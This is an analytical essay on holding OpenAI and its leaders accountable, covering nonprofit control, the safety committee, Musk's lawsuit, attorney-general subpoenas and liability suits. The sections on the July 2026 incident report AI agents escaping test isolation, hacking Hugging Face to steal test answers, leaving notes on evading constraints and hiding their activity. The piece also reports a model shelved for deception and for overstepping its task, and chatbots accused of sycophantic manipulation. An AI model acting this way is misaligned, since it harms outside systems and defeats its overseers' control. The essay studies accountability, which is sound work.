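The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the commercial company's directors, and only it can appoint them. The company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than ordinary balancing. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions and can halt a release even if the model falls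 within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the commercial board but may attend all its meetings.

The attorney general mostly gets information. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a significant loss of its special rights. He cannot veto any of these, but the notice gives him time to go to court. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the memorandum, which neither side can terminate alone.

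Critics found several weaknesses. Experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the commercial company could make the real decisions despite the nonprofit's nominal control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the safety powers but regretted that the mission-only rule didn't cover matters such as lobbying. It also noted that two-thirds of the shareholders can remove directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who put the mission first would therefore risk being removed by investors, even though only the nonprofit could choose a replacement.

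The coalition's more serious worry was that the two boards had almost the same members. If directors think mainly about the commercial company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them means little, because they would be supervising themselves. At first, every director except Kolter sat on both boards. The memorandum required one more nonprofit-only director within a year. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the number of nonprofit-only directors to two out of eleven.

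### The first year

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed twenty OpenAI commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it had kept eight more, mainly because the coalition saw no sign to the contrary. It found three potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit adequate staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the commercial company's directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the open items.

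The score matters less than the number of presumptions behind it. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and nobody outside the company's meetings with the attorneys general knows what it has told them. This secrecy makes compliance and most breaches hard to prove.

The coalition found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company they oversee for most of their information. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the July 2026 incident, but it hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have had a say in whether the tests resumed on 7 July.

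The committee has at least used its powers. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Kolter said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He reported no pushback. This is the best evidence that the committee has a practical effect, although Kolter was describing his own work and the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long or why. No one has shown that the committee has ever permanently blocked a model.

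### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

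Scrapping Astra 6.1 was the kind of decision the restructuring agreements were meant to cover, and it was commercially costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But a manager gave the public explanation, and it remains unclear whether the safety committee ordered the decision, approved it or was only told about it. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part and thought no private company should be making it.

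There are at least three plausible explanations. Management may have acted on its own judgement. It may have expected the committee to refuse, in which case the veto influenced the decision without being used. Or it may have been worried about regulators and customers after a summer of bad publicity. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, warning in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This isn't evidence that he influenced the decision, though the timing is suggestive. The episode shows that OpenAI can hold back a valuable model, but not whether anyone could have forced it to.

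### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission in court. He helped found the organisation in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, the year after he launched xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the court to award $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board.

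A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. A donor who makes an ordinary gift to a charity usually can't sue later over how it is run. The court therefore had to decide whether Musk's early communications with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust, and if so, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a commercial company that the nonprofit no longer fully controlled. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had sued because he couldn't control the company himself.

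After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Because the missed deadline was enough to decide the case, neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust had existed or been breached. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

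The ruling illustrates a general problem with private enforcement. A mission usually erodes gradually, so by the time a donor can show that anything has gone wrong, it may be too late to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Musk was also an unusual donor, because he could afford years of litigation and had a competing company that gave him a reason to pay for it. Few people without such a motive would probably have got as far, though his rivalry with OpenAI doesn't make his legal argument wrong.

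The trial was more useful as a source of information. It produced Kolter's testimony about delayed models and Brockman's disclosure that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company was the part that ensures safety. The restructuring agreements describe them very differently. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, cited its evidence in a letter asking Bonta to revisit his deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

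### Are attorneys general enough?

That letter reflects a common view among charity advocates that only an attorney general can really enforce a charitable mission. The law largely supports this view. Bonta and Jennings can act without owning shares or having donated, and they can issue subpoenas. They have already made OpenAI abandon a plan worth billions of dollars to its investors. No shareholder or donor has achieved anything comparable.

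But the attorneys general succeeded when OpenAI needed them not to object to its reorganisation, which a lawsuit by either state could have delayed for years. Once they agreed, they lost that leverage, and to enforce the conditions they must now detect a breach and prove it. They may regain some leverage when OpenAI lists its shares, if the listing changes the nonprofit's rights enough to require notice.

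Sceptics doubt that the attorneys general have the staff for day-to-day supervision. Delaware needed outside lawyers and bankers to assess a single transaction. California's memorandum requires the nonprofit to pay for experts, but only to review the major changes that require notice. The nonprofit doesn't have to pay for experts to judge whether OpenAI should have restarted a dangerous test, and that judgement requires people who understand how the company trains its models.

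There was also reason to doubt that the attorneys general would be willing to act against OpenAI. The California memorandum opens with praise for the company's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. The state may hesitate to punish a company it is so keen to keep. However, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

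California resolved much of this doubt on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued both OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company over the July 2026 incident. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

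However, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on OpenAI's mission. These laws are probably easier to use, because the state can argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public without proving that any director put profit before the mission. If Bonta wins, he may get stronger safeguards than the restructuring agreements have produced, but the mission-only rule would remain untested in court. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings in the memorandum haven't given the state the information it needs.

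The sceptics are therefore right about supervision, but they underestimated California's willingness to sue. The advocates are right that a charitable mission needs a public enforcer, but such an enforcer helps only with OpenAI, the one leading developer that a charity controls. Anthropic's public purpose has no public enforcer. Its trust can replace directors who neglect that purpose, and shareholders with $2 million of stock can ask a court to review how directors balance it against other interests.

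## Can subpoenas and investigations establish what leaders knew?

Many claims against a company's leaders depend on what they knew and when. The evidence is mostly in internal messages, meeting notes and people's memories, and a company has little reason to volunteer the worst of it. Agencies, courts and legislatures can demand it, and sometimes this works very well. In 2020 a House subcommittee published emails from 2012 in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram partly to neutralise a potential competitor. But evidence of a leader's thinking doesn't always win a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Meta over acquisitions including Instagram and lost in November 2025.

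### How an agency compels disclosure

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand. Before suing anyone, the agency can use it to require documents, written answers or testimony under oath. The commissioners first pass a resolution that lets staff use compulsory powers to investigate a subject. Staff then draft a demand describing the conduct under investigation, and a commissioner signs it. The agency doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing, because the Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate whether the law is being violated "just because it wants assurance that it is not."

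Within about two weeks, the company's lawyers meet the staff and bargain over whose files to search, for which dates and by when. Most disputes end in these talks. If the two sides can't agree, the company can petition to quash or narrow the demand within 20 days of receiving it, or by the deadline for complying if that is sooner. The commissioners decide the petition and rarely grant one. The petition also becomes public, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason to keep bargaining.

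If the petition fails and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. Up to this point, the company has risked no penalty. The judge considers whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is relevant and reasonably specific, and whether it imposes an undue burden. Agencies usually win, although in August 2025 a judge blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anyone who disobeys the court's order is in contempt, and the judge can fine a company for each day it refuses to comply or jail an individual. State attorneys general use a similar process in state courts.

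### How Congress compels disclosure

A congressional committee can subpoena documents or witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on. In the House, most committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. In the Senate, most require the chair to get either the consent of the senior member from the minority party or a committee vote. The minority party can't issue a subpoena alone in either chamber. A witness generally can't ask a court to quash a congressional subpoena in advance. The witness must instead raise any objections with the committee and, if it overrules them, either comply or risk contempt.

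Enforcement is the weak point of a congressional subpoena, because the committee that issues it has to rely on others to act. If a witness refuses to comply, the committee votes to recommend contempt and the full chamber votes on it. The Justice Department can then prosecute the witness for a misdemeanour carrying up to a year in prison, but it does not have to. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months after ignoring a House subpoena, but prosecutors declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also held in contempt. A chamber can instead sue for a court order or have its own officers arrest the witness, though neither chamber has used that power of arrest since the 1930s.

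Enforcing a congressional subpoena can take many months. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site accused of profiting from sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. Ten months is a long time in AI development, and few disputes will unite the whole Senate. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

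A contempt vote can hurt an executive even without a prosecution. In September 2024 the Senate unanimously held Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the bankrupt hospital chain Steward, in criminal contempt for failing to appear, and he resigned within days. But he was already in serious trouble. A founder who controls a majority of shareholder votes at a thriving company could probably endure the embarrassment.

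### What a company can hold back

The most important protection is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer who saw an alarm can't refuse to describe it just because she told the company's lawyer about it, but the company can withhold her message to the lawyer.

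Companies therefore often have a law firm run the investigation after an accident, but this doesn't always keep the findings privileged. In 2020 a judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed such a report anyway. OpenAI could face the same argument over any report that its lawyers commissioned on the July 2026 incident. Congressional committees claim the right to disregard attorney-client privilege, though they seldom insist on it. Executives, unlike companies, can also refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

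Trade secrecy is much weaker protection against an investigator than against the public. An agency can normally see a company's secrets as long as it keeps them confidential, so it may learn a great deal from an investigation while the public learns nothing. Companies have a stronger argument for secrecy when a law requires them to publish. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a suit over such a law, in which Elon Musk's xAI argued that the state could not make it reveal its training data because the data was valuable only while secret.

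Finally, a company can't produce what it no longer has. It can legally delete old records routinely until it can reasonably expect an investigation or a lawsuit, and then it must keep whatever is relevant. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but careless deletion is more common and harder to punish. In 2023 a judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. He told the jury it could assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, which helps a plaintiff win but doesn't recover the messages.

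### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test, and no human had told them to attack.

The earlier warnings included the unauthorised traffic in May, which OpenAI's engineers understood only after the July audit, and the suspicious activity that its responders linked to an evaluation on 27 June. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they had set up there, but that the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting. Yet according to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI maintains that it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about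 the attack, days later.

All of this could be true at once if different people had different pieces of information and nobody put them together. Or somebody senior may have understood the danger and let the tests continue. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing who told whom, which investigators have been trying to find out since OpenAI disclosed the attack in July.

State attorneys general moved first. Some of them were already investigating OpenAI. A coalition had requested information on a wide range of topics in June, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and her counterparts in 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman about the new incident. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, covering:

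- the attack itself, when OpenAI became aware of it, and any internal investigation
- earlier cases in which its agents had broken into computer systems
- notes that agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves, explaining how to escape OpenAI's constraints
- any complaints or recommendations from staff about safeguards, including requests for more human monitoring
- every employee involved in these matters or aware of them.

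They also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it can run them safely.

OpenAI didn't have to stop the tests or hand anything over, because the letter was not a subpoena. Its main legal effect was to put the company on notice. The attorneys general warned that courts could impose sanctions if relevant records disappeared, and after 3 August nobody at OpenAI could plausibly claim not to have expected an investigation. The category covering staff complaints is probably the most useful for establishing what leaders knew, because a rejected request for more monitoring would show that someone had raised the danger and who had dismissed it.

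California announced its own investigation in September. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

The FTC started an investigation over the summer but did not confirm it until around the end of September, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) dates the civil investigative demands to 14 October. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received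 such demands, but did not name them.

### What the investigations have produced

California's inquiry has produced the most information. OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most important fact to come out of any of the inquiries, and OpenAI would probably not have published it unprompted. The office also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and an episode in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

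But the number is little evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew. The state's lawyers complain that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and that the redacted messages it handed over were only "a few dozen external communications". Messages to people outside the company can't show what an engineer told a manager or what a manager told Altman.

The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, so the state evidently hadn't established whether anyone had seen them. Bonta has been blunter in public. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes him as saying that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight. The state can support that statement by showing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous in general. Showing that a particular executive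 knew that these agents had already escaped would be much harder.

These are one side's allegations, and no court has decided whether OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas were adequate. Companies often respond to a broad demand by producing the easy documents first and arguing about the rest. If OpenAI was doing that, the lawsuit makes it harder to continue. Both sides in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge who finds that a company is unlawfully withholding evidence can order it to comply or, in serious cases, treat the disputed facts as proven. The lawsuit is therefore also the state's best means of continuing its investigation.

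The public knows more about what the FTC has asked for than about what it has received. Curi reports that the agency sent each company a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because the agency's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. If a company advertised careful testing and its engineers knew that was false, the contradiction between its advertising and its internal messages could be enough to make the case. A reckless test that deceived no consumer would be harder to fit within that authority.

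Witnesses in an FTC investigation normally testify in private, so Anthropic's executives could answer every question and the public might hear nothing unless the agency sued or settled. In July 2023, for example, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and about a leak of users' data, but it brought no public case over the next two years. Anthropic has told investors that the current investigation could mean significant costs and changes to its models, and has warned them to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

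### Congress and the chief executives

Congress questions AI executives fairly often, but they usually appear by invitation. In May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, mainly to discuss competition with China. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, testified that June to a House committee on China. Another House committee invited Dario Amodei to a December hearing to explain how Chinese hackers had used Anthropic's models. The company instead sent the head of its red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

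Congressional committees issue subpoenas when the majority party cares enough about the issue. In February 2025, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, about foreign governments' demands for censorship.

Between late July and the end of September 2026, members of Congress approached Altman at least five times about the incident without issuing a subpoena. The first contact was friendly. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, reported that Altman was in Washington on 29 July to meet senators. Kanchwala, in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, reported that when Altman was asked whether OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems, he replied that "there could be".

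On 10 August, House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic 23 questions, due two weeks later, and asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold hearings where the chief executives would testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*) pointed out that only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule such hearings. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

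Not all Republicans were so relaxed. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman that cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers the same day, after new press reports that the agents had concealed what they were doing. Hawley then invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September of the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Hawley said Altman declined, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The senators heard from other witnesses, and Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

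After two months of bipartisan alarm, Altman had still not answered questions at a public hearing. Elon Musk's private lawsuit had achieved more in May, when it put Bret Taylor and Zico Kolter on the witness stand. The hearing was useful because it gave senators an expert account of the attack and a reason to consider new laws. But an invitation Altman can decline is almost useless for establishing what he knew. Congress can compel testimony, but until a majority on some committee uses that power, questions from individual members amount to answerability at best.

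### Can investigators find what they need?

Even an investigator with full legal powers has to know what to ask for. The 15 attorneys general based most of their requests on news reports, OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's published technical timeline. They asked about notes that agents left for future versions because journalists had already heard about the notes. A sensible investigator adds a catch-all request, as the states did by asking about any earlier intrusion, but a very broad demand gives the company's lawyers more to dispute.

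A harder problem is that the company may not know either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A subpoena to Anthropic in June for every report on such break-ins would presumably have produced nothing on these incidents, because nobody had noticed them. Investigators can partly get around this by demanding answers as well as documents. An FTC demand can require written reports, so the agency could try to make a company run a search like Anthropic's and describe the results.

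Internal deployment makes this worse because it leaves few outside witnesses. Customers, rivals and independent researchers can examine a released model, but usually only employees see what happens inside a company's own tests. The July attack came to light because its outside victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. When agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, there was no outside victim to report it. In such cases, investigators depend on employees willing to talk, or on laws that require companies to report incidents.

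The records may also be too large or too technical for a government lawyer to read. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker in a single incident. The Iowa Attorney General and her colleagues quoted a press report in which people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that its tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. At many developers, people may not be doing most of the reading. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

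A chief executive could truthfully say in his defence that he knew nothing, because the warning was in a log that no human had opened. But somebody decided how many people would watch the tests, what would trigger an alarm and whether to restart after a problem. Those decisions leave ordinary records, such as budgets, staffing requests and emails approving a restart, which a lawyer can read without technical training. The records can't prove that a leader knew about the escape, but they may prove that he chose to remain uninformed.

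Investigators can use AI to examine the logs too. Courts have let lawyers sort documents with machine learning since 2012, and current models can read both prose and computer logs. Courts can also order companies to hand over very large sets of records. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. An attorney general with two engineers could have a model flag every test in which an agent reached an outside network, then have the engineers check the results. The engineers would also need to check a sample of the logs the model didn't flag, in case it missed an incident. The best models come from the companies under investigation and their rivals. An agency that didn't want to show them its evidence could run a somewhat weaker open model on its own computers.

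The volume of records is an obstacle, but probably a shrinking one. California lacks OpenAI's internal messages, and it needs a judge's order or the company's cooperation to get them. Volume hasn't held the state back, since a lawyer could read a few dozen redacted messages in an afternoon without AI.

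## Does legal liability reach the people in charge?

People injured by AI can sue for compensation, and the records that investigators want from AI companies would help them too. Most of their claims fall under tort law, the part of civil law that makes wrongdoers pay for the harm they cause. Many recent suits name a chief executive as well as his company, but no court appears to have ordered the head of a leading AI developer to pay for harm a model caused.

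### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and thereby caused her a kind of damage the law compensates. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than whether the maker was careless. A design is defective, roughly, if a safer and practical alternative would have avoided the harm, and a missing warning can also make a product defective. In principle, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm however careful it was. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) points out that, in practice, even this "strict" liability involves asking what the maker could have foreseen.

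Suppose a man becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot, and his family sues. The developer will probably reply that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words, that he was already ill and that millions of people use the product safely. The family can argue that a model trained to please people will sometimes agree with their delusions, and that the developer knew this and could have tested for it. It doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted any particular sentence. Causation is often harder to prove, particularly if someone died as the immediate result of their own decision.

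Petrin finds that courts have handled AI liability fairly well so far, mainly by examining how a company designed, tested and supervised its system. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. Petrin concludes from these cases that releasing a system known to make mistakes doesn't by itself make the developer liable, and that warnings and reasonable precautions count in the developer's favour.

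### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had supplied the company with computing power and later rehired both men.

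In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, so they owed a duty to take precautions. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. She also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped to distribute it.

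These rulings decided whether the case could go ahead, and Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, but he also thought their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

Conway postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the two founders. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) wrongly announced that the court had jurisdiction because of their personal involvement. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules didn't give the court power over them, so she had to argue that the company was their alter ego. Conway gave her time to gather evidence for this and let the founders renew their objection in 90 days.

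No court decided the matter. In January 2026 the company, the founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the terms weren't immediately available, so the public doesn't know whether either founder paid anything.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits against Sam Altman

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, says the complaint alleges that ChatGPT made Adam dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions for suicide. Other families also sued. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven complaints alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative and dangerously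 sycophantic (too eager to agree with users).

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge put the Raines' case and about a dozen others under common management (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the court was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

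The most serious allegations about leaders' own conduct concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Seven suits filed that April allege that OpenAI's safety team had reviewed the shooter's account eight months earlier, found a credible threat and urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and only closed the account, and the shooter then opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologised, but the company hasn't conceded legal liability. In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

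States have also sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mostly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the courts may have to decide whether a developer can be liable for its internal tests as well as its products.

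The closest cases to reach a verdict are from March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users. The New Mexico case cost Meta $375 million in damages (The Straits Times, *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case*, 2026), which is less than the company's revenue in a day.

### Why the company usually pays

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the company's debts. A claimant can sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold the owners liable. In Florida, she must show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no separate existence, that they used the corporate form for fraud or some other improper purpose, and that this misuse injured her. Control alone isn't enough, so Mark Zuckerberg's majority of Meta's votes doesn't make him liable for Meta's debts.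 Executives who own no shares don't owe their company's debts either.

A court may also lack jurisdiction over an executive who lives elsewhere. Shazeer asked to be dismissed from a Texas case about Character.AI, arguing that he had no connection with the state, as MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reported.

If a claimant wins against an executive personally, the company can often reimburse him, which lawyers call indemnification. Delaware law allows a company to cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and damages in a suit by outsiders, as long as he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that his actions served the company's interests or at least didn't harm them. The company can also pay his lawyers during the case. These rules have a sensible purpose, since few people would run a hospital or an airline if they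 could lose their house over one bad decision.

Directors' and officers' insurance covers many of the remaining costs, including some that the company isn't allowed to reimburse or can't afford. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a final judgment establishes it, so executives and insurers both have reason to settle first. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found that over 25 years, outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money in only 13 cases.

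Death and injury claims are a partial exception, because these policies commonly exclude bodily harm. In a case like the Raines', Altman's protection would come mostly from OpenAI, and it would be worthless if OpenAI went bankrupt. Executives are therefore most exposed after a disaster that bankrupts the company, but even a billionaire's fortune would cover only a small part of the damage.

### When executives are personally liable

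People who commit a tort at work are personally liable for it, even if their employer is liable too. The corporate form doesn't protect an executive who orders or takes part in a dangerous act. This is why the Tumbler Ridge complaints stress that leaders overruled the safety team. If Altman made that decision, his lawyers would have to defend it on its merits. If someone else made it and he never heard of it, the claim against him is much weaker. In either case, the plaintiffs can easily sue him by name, which gives them a better chance of questioning him under oath.

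Securities fraud is another exception. Investors who sue under the main federal rule must show that someone knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to them, and that they lost money because of it. The rule also covers private companies. Prosecutors used federal fraud law to send Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, to prison for more than 11 years.

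Listing adds a stricter rule. A company's chief executive and most of its directors must sign the registration statement for a public offering. If it contains a serious falsehood, buyers of the shares can sue the people who signed it without proving that anyone meant to deceive, and the signatories escape only by showing that they investigated properly. Since its November listing, Anthropic's leaders have been in this position. If its prospectus had described a safeguard that wasn't working, they could owe money to investors who bought the stock before the price fell. (Nobody has shown that it did.)

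Honest disclosure is a good defence to such a suit, so securities law encourages companies to admit risks more than to reduce them. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning that security problems were possible without disclosing one it had already found. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Similarly, an AI developer that warns investors its agents "may" escape could be misleading them if the agents already have. Any money recovered would go to investors, not to the people the agents harmed.

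Criminal law can punish executives with imprisonment, which no company can reimburse, but prosecutors normally have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026). Any such case faces a difficulty that Petrin identifies, because AI can cause harm without anyone at the company having the guilty state of mind the offence requires.

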